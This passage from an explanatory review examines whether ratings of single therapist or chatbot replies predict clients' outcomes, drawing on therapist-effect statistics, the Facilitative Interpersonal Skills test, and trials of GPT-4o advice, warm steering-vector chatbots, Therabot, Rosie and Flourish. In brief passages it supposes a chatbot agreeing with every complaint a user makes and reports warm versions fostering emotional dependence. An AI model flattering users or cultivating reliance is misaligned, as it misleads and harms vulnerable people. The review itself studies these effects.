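| Crits-Christoph and colleagues (1991) | 27 treatment groups | 8.6% | 0 to 49% |
| Baldwin and Imel (2013) | 46 studies, 1,218 therapists | 5% | 0 to 55% |
| Johns and colleagues (2019) | 20 studies from 2012 to 2016 | 5% | 0.2 to 29% |

Average therapist effects agree more closely than the results of individual studies. Half of the studies in Baldwin and Imel's review had nine therapists or fewer, and one unusual therapist can dominate the result of a study that small. Johns and colleagues describe a trial with ten therapists in which the therapist effect was 29% but disappeared when the researchers left out one therapist. Among the 20 newer studies, those with more therapists tended to find smaller effects (a rank correlation of −0.67), and Johns and colleagues suspect that researchers report large effects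 from small studies too often.

This also makes it harder to compare trials with ordinary care. Baldwin and Imel found a smaller effect in trials (3%) than in ordinary care (7%), as one would expect if therapists in trials are selected and supervised. Johns and colleagues found the reverse, with at least 8% in trials and about 5% in ordinary care, but they had only three trials.

Therapists seem to differ more with very ill patients. The average therapist effect was about 3% in university counselling centres and 13% or more in specialist services. Only two studies covered specialist services, and both were small, so their high figures could reflect either the severity of the illness or the small samples. A large study by Saxon and Barkham provides better evidence. It found a therapist effect of 1% to 10%, depending on how ill patients were at the start. If this holds generally, choosing a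 therapist carefully matters more for someone who is severely ill than for someone with mild distress, who could see almost any therapist.

Severity can also create a false therapist effect. If a clinic sends its hardest cases to the same few therapists, their results will look poor however skilled they are. Most researchers adjust for patients' initial scores, but they can't adjust for differences in severity that nobody recorded. Johns and colleagues describe a comparison of a Swedish clinic and an American counselling centre. Therapists accounted for 6 to 10% of the variation at the clinic, but there was no therapist effect on the overall score at the counselling centre. The Swedish clinic had used patients' scores to decide who treated them, which may explain part of the difference.

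The size of the therapist effect also depends on which scores are analysed. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) found an effect of 1% on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, while Firth and colleagues found 6 to 7% in a very similar service with the same questionnaires. Ali and colleagues analysed patients' scores at every session without adjusting for how ill they were at the start. More than half of the variation was therefore between patients, some of whom were more depressed than others throughout, which makes the therapists' share look small.

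Some researchers think the apparent differences between therapists are entirely a methodological artefact, according to *The Role of Practitioner Resilience and Mindfulness in Effective Practice*. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites several studies that found no significant differences between therapists who treated one disorder with one protocol. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports that, in a depression trial, therapists accounted for 16% of the variation in clinicians' ratings of depression among patients who had psychodynamic therapy, but only 2% among those who had CBT. The true gap is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29 percentage points. A detailed protocol may make therapists more alike, which could explain why some studies find differences between them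 and others don't.

The Stockholm study of routine CBT had a more extreme version of the same problem. Bergvall and colleagues found that therapists accounted for 17% of the variation on the PHQ-9, although ratings of their competence didn't predict which patients did well. On the main measure, therapists accounted for 1%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 99%. With fewer than four patients per therapist, researchers can learn almost nothing about how much therapists differ.

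### What 5% means for one patient

A therapist effect of 5% is larger than it sounds, because it is a share of the variance in outcomes. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so a patient whose therapist is one standard deviation better than average can expect an outcome 0.22 standard deviations better. On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5, that is 1.1 points.

Suppose half of an average therapist's patients recover, and therapists account for only 5% of the variation in outcomes. The recovery rate would be about 59% for a therapist one standard deviation better than average, 68% for a therapist two standard deviations better, and 32% for a therapist two standard deviations worse. The best therapists can therefore have twice the recovery rate of the worst, as several studies in Johns and colleagues' review found, even though therapists account for little of the variation.

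Now suppose a test of therapists' skill correlates with their true quality at 0.5, which would be very good for any test of job performance. Its correlation with individual patients' outcomes would be

0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11

A patient whose therapist scored above average on the test would have about a 54% chance of an above-average outcome, compared with 50% if the test were worthless. A perfect test would raise this only to 57%. A test can therefore correlate weakly with individual outcomes and still be very good at identifying better therapists.

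The same arithmetic limits how well any fixed quality of a therapist can predict outcomes. If therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, no such quality can correlate with individual outcomes at more than 0.22. The alliance correlates with individual outcomes at 0.28, so in studies with a typical therapist effect, some of that correlation must come from differences between patients of the same therapist.

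### The Facilitative Interpersonal Skills test

The closest human counterpart to rating a chatbot's single replies is the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills test, which the psychologist Timothy Anderson and colleagues developed at Ohio University. A therapist watches eight short clips of difficult clients and answers each one as if the client were in the room. Trained raters then score the answers.

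The clips come from recordings of real therapy sessions that had become tense. Actors learned the transcripts and performed them facing the camera. There are four clients, with two clips each:

- An angry man or woman who tells the therapist, "You can't help me."
- A withdrawn client who doesn't know what to talk about.
- A confused client who gives way on everything and wants only the therapist's opinion.
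- A controlling client who finds fault with everyone, including the therapist.

In the original version, therapists speak their answers alone in an office, and a recorder captures their first attempt. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5, starting from a neutral 3, on qualities such as verbal fluency, emotional expression, persuasiveness, hopefulness, warmth, empathy and the ability to form a bond. Later versions also cover the ability to repair a damaged relationship.

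Here are two invented replies to the angry client, who has just said that therapy is useless. One therapist answers, "I've helped plenty of people with this problem." Another says, "You've come here for weeks and you feel no better. I'd be fed up too. What have I been missing?" The second reply would probably score higher for empathy and repair because it accepts the complaint and gives the client a reason to keep talking. The first might score well for confidence, but it starts an argument.

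Raters agree well on these scores. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* cites a meta-analysis in which reliability was between 0.80 and 0.95 except in two cases (0.61 and 0.69). The Stanford psychiatrists agreed far less about chatbot replies. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the test's scores often combine many answers and qualities. However, the test's raters also get a detailed manual and much more practice using it.

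### Do the scores predict how clients fare?

Three studies by Anderson's group compared therapists' scores on the clips with their clients' earlier or later progress. In each study, the therapists also completed the Social Skills Inventory, a 90-item questionnaire on which people rate their own social skills.

| Study | Who gave the therapy | Clients | Did clip scores predict improvement? | Did self-rated social skill? |
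|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling centre, 2009 | 25 therapists, most of them licensed | 1,141 | Yes | No |
| Randomised trial, 2015 | 23 doctoral students | 45, plus 20 without treatment | Not by themselves | Yes |
| Trainees, 2016 | 44 graduate students | 117 | Yes, in shorter therapies | No |

Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, tested therapists at a university counselling centre whose clients had completed a 45-item questionnaire about distress before every session. Clients' scores fell by about one point per session on average, and a fall of 14 points counts as reliable improvement. For most therapists, the average fall was between 0.67 and 1.29 points. One therapist's clients improved by only 0.27 points per session, and the team excluded this therapist from the main analysis as an outlier.

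Among the other 24, the correlation between clip scores and clients' rate of improvement was 0.47. With so few therapists, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.73. In the team's model, clients of a therapist who scored one standard deviation higher improved by roughly 0.14 points more per session. Over the average nine sessions, that adds up to a little over one point, a difference few clients would notice.

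Older therapists also had better results, but age no longer predicted results once the model included clip scores and self-rated social skill. Anderson and colleagues suggest that experience builds the skills that the clips measure. Because age and clip scores had a correlation of 0.45, 24 therapists are too few to separate the two with much confidence. The therapists' sex, school of therapy and share of working time spent with clients made no clear difference.

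The main weakness is that three-quarters of the client scores used to check the test's predictions dated from before the therapists took it. A therapist whose clients had been doing well may have answered the clips with more hope and confidence because of that.

The 2016 study avoided this problem by testing trainees before they had any training. Slavin-Mulford (2016), in *Therapist Characteristics that Impact Outcome*, describes it as evidence that students already differ in their ability to help people when they arrive at graduate school. But Heinonen and Nissen-Lie, in *The professional and personal characteristics of effective psychotherapists*, report that the trainees' scores predicted outcomes in therapies of 4, 8 and 12 sessions, less strongly in those of 16, and not at all by 20. Perhaps clients of the more skilful trainees improve sooner and other clients catch up, or perhaps clients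 who stay for 20 sessions have problems that warmth and persuasion can't improve. The study had fewer than three clients per trainee, so the pattern could also be partly chance.

### A trial with biologists and historians

*Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) is the most ambitious of the three studies. The team selected doctoral students with high or low interpersonal skills. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and twelve had no training in therapy and were studying subjects such as biology, chemistry and history. The clients were undergraduates who met the criteria for a psychological disorder but had not sought help. The team randomly assigned them to seven weekly sessions with a student from one of the groups or to no treatment.

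Clients of high-skill students improved by 1.39 points per session, and clients of low-skill students by 0.62. From start to finish, average distress scores fell by 27 points for clients of high-skill students, 14 for clients of low-skill students and 10 for people who had no treatment. On this measure, clients of low-skill students did not do clearly better than untreated people. Training made no difference to clients' results.

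The team chose the groups mainly by self-rated social skill, so the trial doesn't show that scores on single replies can identify people who will help others. Only the high-skill group also had to do well on the clips, and the team moved two students who had rated themselves highly but did badly on the clips to the low-skill group. When the team tested each measure separately, self-rated social skill predicted improvement and the clip score did not, which is the opposite of the 2009 result.

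That failure is weak evidence against the clips, because there were only 23 students, the two measures overlapped heavily (a correlation of 0.60), and the team had already removed everyone with average social skills. But the trial can't count as a success for the clips either. Its results exclude people who dropped out early, six from the low-skill group and one from the high-skill group. The true gap was larger than the published one if those six left because they disliked their therapist, and smaller if they left because they felt better.

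The finding about training also calls for caution, because the clinical students were only partway through their courses and nobody asked them to use a particular technique. Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, report mixed evidence on whether ordinary training raises scores on the clips. In one study, students further through a five-year psychology degree scored higher, but another study that followed students over time found no such link.

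### Other tests of therapists' skill

A study by Schöttke and colleagues gives some independent support. They showed trainees a provocative film of a therapy session, and observers rated how the trainees discussed it in a group. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie report that trainees who were clear, warm and good at taking criticism later had better results in both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. Ratings of the same trainees' interpersonal skills from an interview did not predict their results. Watching how trainees handle a difficult exchange may therefore be a better way to predict their results than asking them about themselves.

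However, when a researcher adapted the scale from the clips to rate real sessions that were going badly, therapists' rated skills did not predict how well treatment worked. Rating the same qualities therefore isn't enough to predict outcomes, and the clips may do so partly because of how the test is set up.

Results for self-rated social skill are inconsistent. *Why are some therapists more effective than others?* found that therapists who rated their skill higher had better outcomes for depression but not for anxiety, in a sample of only 18 therapists. One reason may be that people judge their own skill poorly. In *The Role of Trait Empathy and State‐Level Emotion in Predicting Helpers' Facilitative Interpersonal Skill* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 96 students interested in the helping professions typed replies to clips and then rated themselves. Their self-ratings averaged 3.7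 out of 5, trained judges' ratings averaged 2.7, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.43.

### Why clips might succeed where session ratings fail

The correlation of 0.47 in the 2009 study is higher than the 0.07 that Webb and colleagues found for competence mostly because the two figures describe different things. The 0.47 relates therapists' scores to the average progress of their caseloads, while most research on session ratings relates a rating of one patient's therapy to that patient's outcome. With a therapist effect of 5%, a correlation of 0.47 with therapists' quality becomes about 0.10 with individual outcomes. The clips may therefore predict one person's outcome only slightly better than session ratings do.

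The studies also differed in caseload size, which affects how reliably a therapist's average outcome reflects their quality. Therapists had an average of 46 clients each in the 2009 study and 3.7 in the Stockholm study. If the therapist effect was 5%, the reliability of those averages was about 0.71 in the 2009 study and 0.16 in the Stockholm study. A true correlation of 0.5 between skill and therapist quality would then have appeared as 0.42 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. A correlation of 0.20 would have been very hard to detect among the 23 Stockholm therapists.

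But every therapist responds to the same clients in the clips, so differences between patients can't distort the scores. The Stockholm role-play had this advantage too, but its raters looked for skill in CBT rather than the ability to stay warm and persuasive with someone hostile.

Anderson's theory is that difficult clients expose differences between therapists that easy ones hide. The 2026 study casts some doubt on this. Students responded to four hard clips and four ordinary ones, in which the same clients talked about their problems without challenging the therapist. They scored slightly lower on the hard clips (2.66 compared with 2.82), but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, so the students ranked in almost the same order on both. The students were not therapists and had no clients, so hard clips might still predict outcomes better. But using harder messages won't necessarily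 improve a developer's test.

Pooling replies makes a student's score much more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the 0.91 implies that two single replies by the same student would correlate at about 0.72, even with four judges scoring each reply on eight qualities. Eight replies together would have a reliability of about 0.95. In the 2009 study, two raters scored eight answers on ten items, so each therapist's total rested on 160 ratings and would hardly be affected by an odd remark or a careless rating.

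The total describes the therapist rather than the individual replies. The clients were actors on film, so nobody received these replies, and the studies can't show whether a better answer to the angry client would have helped that client more. The studies bear on the human version of the better-model claim but don't test the better-response claim.

A total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one therapist averages 3 on all eight clips, while another averages 3.5 on six clips but 1.5 on the two with the angry client. Both average 3 overall, but the second would be a poor choice for an angry client. The 2009 study can't show how well the test detects therapists with very poor results, because the team left the only clear example out of the main analysis.

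### A chatbot as one therapist with millions of patients

*Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* describes a version of this test for therapy by text message. Therapists answer eight written messages, and trained observers score the replies on qualities that include sensitivity to the medium. The researchers used software to automate the scoring. A developer could send the same eight messages to every new chatbot model and have a score within a day.

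If we treat a model as a single therapist, small differences in its outcomes matter more because it has so many users. Suppose half of a model's depressed users recover within two months, and a new version improves the average outcome by 0.02 standard deviations, or a tenth of a point on the PHQ-9. No user would notice, but about 50.8% would now recover, or 8,000 more per million. A randomised trial would need nearly 80,000 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

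A shared chatbot's faults can also reach more people than one therapist's. The therapist with very poor results in the 2009 study treated only 50 of the 1,141 clients. If a popular chatbot had the same weakness, it could affect every user who brought up that kind of problem, and a user who tried again the next day would get the same chatbot.

Checking whether test scores predict outcomes is harder for models than for therapists because there are fewer models. The sample size is the number of therapists or models, however many clients or users each one has. A researcher needs about 29 of either to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With five models, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant. Successive models from one company also share data and training methods, so five of them may provide less information than five unrelated therapists.

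In other respects, models are easier to study than therapists. A developer can randomly assign thousands of users to each model. Even if differences between models accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in outcomes, a model's average outcome across 10,000 users would have a reliability of 0.91. A developer with only three models could create 30 variants by changing their instructions, for example by telling them to ask more questions or give less advice. The results would then apply to differences produced by instructions, but perhaps not to differences between companies' models.

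Models also change faster than therapists. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie cite evidence that therapists who are more effective with earlier patients tend to be more effective with later ones too, so a therapist's test score may still be informative three years later. A developer may replace a chatbot within months or change its instructions overnight, and would then have to check again whether the chatbot's score predicts users' outcomes.

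### Why a chatbot's high score may mean less

The largest obstacle to using the test on chatbots is that people and language models may produce good replies for different reasons. A therapist who can give a warm and sensible reply within seconds of being insulted probably also stays calm in real sessions, listens closely, and notices what a client has stopped talking about. The eight replies predict outcomes, to the extent that they do, because these abilities tend to go together in people. In the trial with doctoral students, clip scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.68 with three questionnaire measures of social skill, empathy and sociability.

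A language model doesn't have to control its temper to write a patient reply to an insult, so the reply is weak evidence that it will do the other things a calm therapist does. Similarly, a child who can multiply large numbers in her head is probably good at mathematics in general, but fast multiplication doesn't show that a calculator can solve a geometry problem. A chatbot might score 5 for empathy on all eight messages and still agree with every complaint a user makes about his wife over a month.

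In the 2009 study, therapists averaged about 3 out of 5, and their scores varied widely. Models may score too close together for the test to distinguish them, as the top five did on HealthBench-Psych, even if they handle long conversations very differently.

Training on the test would make it an even weaker predictor of client outcomes. Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues report that targeted teaching can raise people's scores, but the studies of clients mostly measured skills that therapists already had. Those studies therefore don't show that someone who practises for the clips goes on to help clients more. This doubt is stronger for AI, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar messages.

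Some differences between chatbots and therapists favour using the test on chatbots. Scores on the clips predicted improvement best in short therapies, and many people use a chatbot for only a few conversations. The text version of the test is also closer to what a chatbot does than spoken answers are to an hour of therapy, where tone of voice, silences and facial expressions matter. A low score may also be more informative than a high one. If a model responds defensively to "You can't help me" in the test, it will probably do the same with real users.

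## Trials that measured how chatbot users fared

Research on human therapists is only indirect evidence of how ratings of a chatbot's replies relate to its users' health. Several teams have run trials in which people talk to a chatbot and report their wellbeing or symptoms days, weeks or months later. These trials provide the outcome data that rating studies lack, but few collected expert ratings.

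### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary personal advice on 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions were about the participant's problem, and the ninth, used for comparison, was about a hobby or interest.

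The eight advice versions covered every combination of three features: instructions that stressed safety, instructions to give specific and practical advice, and access to the person's details and questionnaire answers. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem and 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Advice about a hobby could be a suggestion of board games to try. Even among people who described their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice.

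The team measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Positive numbers in the table mean the first group did better, and the ranges are the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a problem, against discussed a hobby | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
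| Followed advice on a problem, against did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice on a hobby, against did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

People who talked about a problem felt slightly worse at first than those who talked about a hobby, and no different a few weeks later. One unit on scores of this kind is usually close to one standard deviation. If that is true here, the trial rules out all but a tiny lasting advantage for discussing a problem.

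People who followed the advice ended up better off than those who didn't, but the advice probably wasn't the reason. The gap was at least as large for advice about hobbies, and it had appeared by the end of the conversation, before anyone could have acted on the advice. Cheerful or motivated people may just be more likely to follow advice.

Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, and the share was similar regardless of what they had talked about. A developer who had followed only the people seeking advice might have blamed the chatbot for these cases.

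Wellbeing returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither type of conversation had a lasting effect, but the trial can't confirm this because it had no group without a conversation. Most participants also weren't in serious distress, and each had only one conversation. Three weeks may be too short for good advice to improve wellbeing, since someone who took good advice about changing jobs might still be waiting for replies to applications.

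### What the trial's harm ratings can show

Luettgau and colleagues used expert ratings to build a safety filter for this trial. Licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors graded about 6,700 examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), with at least two experts grading each example. The experts agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. The researchers left out graders whose kappa was below 0.21, removed examples on which the grades still differed too much, and trained a small language model on the remaining 6,274.

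The trained model distinguished safe advice (0 or 1) from clearly harmful advice (3 or 4) with 96% accuracy. It would probably do worse on ordinary conversations, because this test left out the middle grade and the team had already removed examples on which the experts disagreed. Its accuracy in assigning exact grades was 70%.

During the trial, the filter checked each reply before the user saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any that it flagged. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not read the replies that the filter left unflagged. Instructing GPT-4o to put safety first made no clear difference.

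Luettgau and colleagues don't report whether the harm grades predicted anyone's later wellbeing, and the trial could hardly have detected such a link. The filter had removed the worst replies, and even without it, too few people would have received harmful ones to produce a strong correlation. If each of those 22 people had ended up half a standard deviation worse off because of a harmful reply, the correlation between receiving one and later wellbeing would still have been only about −0.05 across the whole sample. A reader could easily mistake such a weak correlation for evidence that harmful advice hardly matters.

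The comparison between problems and hobbies doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on some replies being better than others. It tests whether advice that was nearly all acceptable helped people more than casual conversation, and there was no sign that it did.

### Favourable ratings and no lasting benefit

The raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's advice to popular Reddit comments, even when they imagined the person several months later. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues does not show that these raters were wrong, because it compared a chatbot's advice with a chatbot's small talk rather than with advice from people. GPT-4o may well give better advice than Reddit commenters do, even if neither changes how people feel three weeks later.

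The settings differed too. Kumar's raters read a single reply to someone who had posted about self-discipline. In the trial, GPT-4o held conversations with users under instructions written by the researchers, and a filter checked its replies. The users were paid volunteers who chose a problem because the study asked for one. People who post on a forum on their own initiative may have more to gain or lose from the advice they get.

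A fairer test of the raters' forecast would be to randomly assign people with similar problems to get advice from GPT-4o or from a person, then follow both groups. If the two groups did equally well, a developer would have learned nothing about this outcome from the raters' preference, although users might still have had reasons to prefer the clearer advice.

The trial weakly tested whether specific, practical advice, which expert rubrics often reward, helps users. Telling GPT-4o to give such advice made no clear difference to users' later wellbeing. However, the instruction barely changed how often the chatbot gave advice, so a larger difference in practicality might still matter.

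### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a chatbot's manner much more sharply. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of the model. These ranged from the coldest, which was formal and distant, to the warmest, which joked, talked about its own feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user.

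The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version of the chatbot, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier conversations. Participants rated every conversation from 0 to 100. At the start and end of the month, they also completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing.

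| Measure | Warm versions against cold ones | Personal topics against politics |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | 5.4 points higher | 2.1 points higher |
| How engaging it was | 7.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | 4.3 points lower |
| Emotional health after a month, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

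Users of the warm versions were also in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100. The trial directly tested the better-model claim, with users' liking as the surrogate. Users liked the warm versions more, but neither their emotional health nor their social health was measurably better at the end of the month.

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. A developer who tested these versions for one afternoon would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones in week four, and would have learned nothing about users' health.

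Ratings of helpfulness matched health outcomes somewhat better than ratings of liking did. Users did not rate warmer chatbots as more helpful. They rated conversations on personal topics as less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse after those conversations. Two comparisons are too few to show that helpfulness ratings predict health, but a developer choosing one question to ask users might do better with "Did this help?" than with "Did you like it?"

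Wanting to keep using a chatbot was also a poor sign of benefit. Warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but feel sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

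Everyone in the trial had agreed to a fixed schedule, which may have hidden one way that liking a chatbot could help. Outside a study, people stop using a chatbot that bores them, and then even excellent advice can't help them. The participants were also members of the public, many of whom had little depression or anxiety to begin with, so their symptoms had little room to improve.

### Memory and personal details

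*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users' alliance with a chatbot grows if it remembers what they have told it. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept nothing from earlier days, another received summaries of the person's previous conversations, and a third received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

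People noticed the personal touches but felt no closer to the chatbots that used them. Closeness differed by 0.03 standard deviations between the versions with and without memory. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. The same model would therefore have scored better in a survey on Friday than in one on Monday.

The study also found an effect that nobody could see in a single reply. After five days, people who had used the version without personal information or the version with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the survey did not show the same drop with friends and experts. Participants only reported how comfortable they felt, and nobody checked whether they actually talked to their friends less. Every group used a chatbot, so the drop might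 have come from a week of thinking about difficult relationships.

Akbulut and colleagues report no measure of symptoms or general wellbeing, so their trial can't link ratings to either. Kirk and colleagues measured health and found that memory made no clear difference. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people whose chatbot had their details scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies. So far, there is little sign that memory alone builds a bond that makes people healthier. But a month may be too short to tell, and none of the researchers set out to recruit people who were ill.

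### Users' liking and experts' approval

Kirk's trial reports no ratings from clinicians, so its result can't show whether expert ratings predict outcomes. Clinicians might have rated the warm versions lower. A chatbot that claims to have feelings would score lower under a rubric that discourages emotional reliance, even if users enjoyed those claims.

Users and experts know different things about a reply, so they may rate it differently. A man who stopped taking trains after a panic attack might give a 5 to a reply that taught him a breathing exercise and a 3 to one that told him to ride one stop the next day, while a clinician might reverse those scores.

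The clinician knows what usually helps people with panic, but the man knows whether he can face the journey and whether he is about to close the app. The clinician's rating will have been the better forecast if the man follows the plan and improves, while the man's own rating will have been better if the plan scares him away from the app for good.

Luettgau and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation. People were more likely to follow the advice if they said they intended to or found it surprising. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable it was did not clearly predict whether they followed it.

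Because users and experts make different mistakes, their ratings could be more useful together. In a hypothetical example where each has a correlation of 0.10 with later improvement, combining them would raise the correlation to 0.14 if the two were unrelated, but only to about 0.12 if they had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Even the unrelated ratings would leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

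### Therabot and Rosie

The trials described so far mostly involved people who weren't ill. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list.

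Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the results for both groups. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points on the waiting list, so people who were only waiting improved about half as much as those who used the chatbot. The difference of 3.7 points is still large, and most patients would notice it.

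Gallagher's article is mainly about Rosie, which had no measurable effect on depression or anxiety. The two trials differed in almost every important way.

| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| People | 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms | 400 people from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old |
| Depression at the start | High enough to need treatment in those recruited for depression | Median of 3 on the PHQ-9 |
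| What the chatbot did | Therapy | Answered health questions |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Monthly children's books and optional contact with staff |
| Last measurement | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Difference in depression scores | 3.7 points in the chatbot's favour | 0.23 points in the chatbot's favour (from 1.05 better to 0.59 worse) |

Differences in starting symptoms alone could produce much of this contrast. A person who starts at 3 on the PHQ-9 can't improve by 3.7 points. If a chatbot cut everyone's score by a quarter, someone who started at 16 would improve by 4 points, and someone who started at 3 would improve by less than 1. The Rosie trial's results are compatible with a benefit that small, so a chatbot that reduced everyone's symptoms by the same proportion could have had the same result.

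A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, and some may delay seeking other help because their turn is coming, while those given the chatbot have something new to try and a reason to expect improvement. In the Rosie trial, the comparison group also received something pleasant every month and could talk to the staff, which the investigators think may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

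A chatbot's measured benefit can shrink over time, because users may lose interest after the first few weeks while people in the comparison group recover or find treatment elsewhere. An eight-week trial can't show whether chatbot users stay better off or only recover sooner. A longer trial could, but researchers could hardly leave depressed people on a waiting list for a year.

Rosie also had a different purpose from a therapy chatbot. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* describes an app with a question-and-answer chatbot, daily health tips, videos and a discussion forum. Rosie might have given excellent answers about feeding a baby without affecting anyone's depression.

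A chatbot designed for therapy can apparently help new mothers. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes a trial of 184 women who had given birth within the past six months and had screened positive for symptoms. Those who used Woebot, an older chatbot that delivers CBT, improved more than those on a waiting list, and the difference lasted through the sixth week. The trial differed from Rosie's in symptoms, comparison group, length and type of chatbot, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

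These accounts of Therabot and Rosie include no expert ratings of individual replies, so it is unknown whether Therabot's replies would have scored higher than Rosie's or whether better replies explain its better results. An evaluator who had rated both chatbots might have taken the difference between their trial results as evidence that the ratings predict outcomes, even though the trial designs could have produced that difference.

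### A wellbeing app for students

Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on which outcomes a trial measures. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot encourages students to keep a journal, practise mindfulness and spend time with other people. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or to wait. After six weeks, app users reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. The trial found no clear change in depression, anxiety or stress.

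The trial was neither a clear success nor a clear failure, though a developer could have described it as either, depending on which questionnaire it had chosen in advance. The app was meant to build wellbeing in students who mostly weren't ill, and it may have done that. But the students knew whether they had the app, and Cachia and colleagues accept that the attention alone might explain some of the benefit. The team also tested about a dozen outcomes, and several of the six positive results only just reached statistical significance. Chance could explain one or two of them, but is unlikely to explain all six.

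Two of the six researchers are employees and directors of Flourish Science, the company behind the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges, declared no conflicts. The team registered its plans in advance. The paper reports no expert ratings of the chatbot's replies. The researchers recommend that future studies use conversation records to find out which parts of the app produce which benefits.

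### What the pooled trials show

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the newest meta-analysis of generative chatbots, which write their own replies. The meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 20 randomised trials. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about one point on the PHQ-9. With a more cautious method of calculating the interval, the result was compatible with no effect. The reduction in anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

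Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Few followed participants for more than three months. The average combines trials with very different results, so it is a poor forecast for any particular chatbot.

The generative chatbots showed more empathy than older, rule-based ones, and people used them more, but users didn't report a stronger alliance with them than with other conversational programs. This bears directly on ratings because it suggests that empathetic wording alone isn't enough to build a working relationship.

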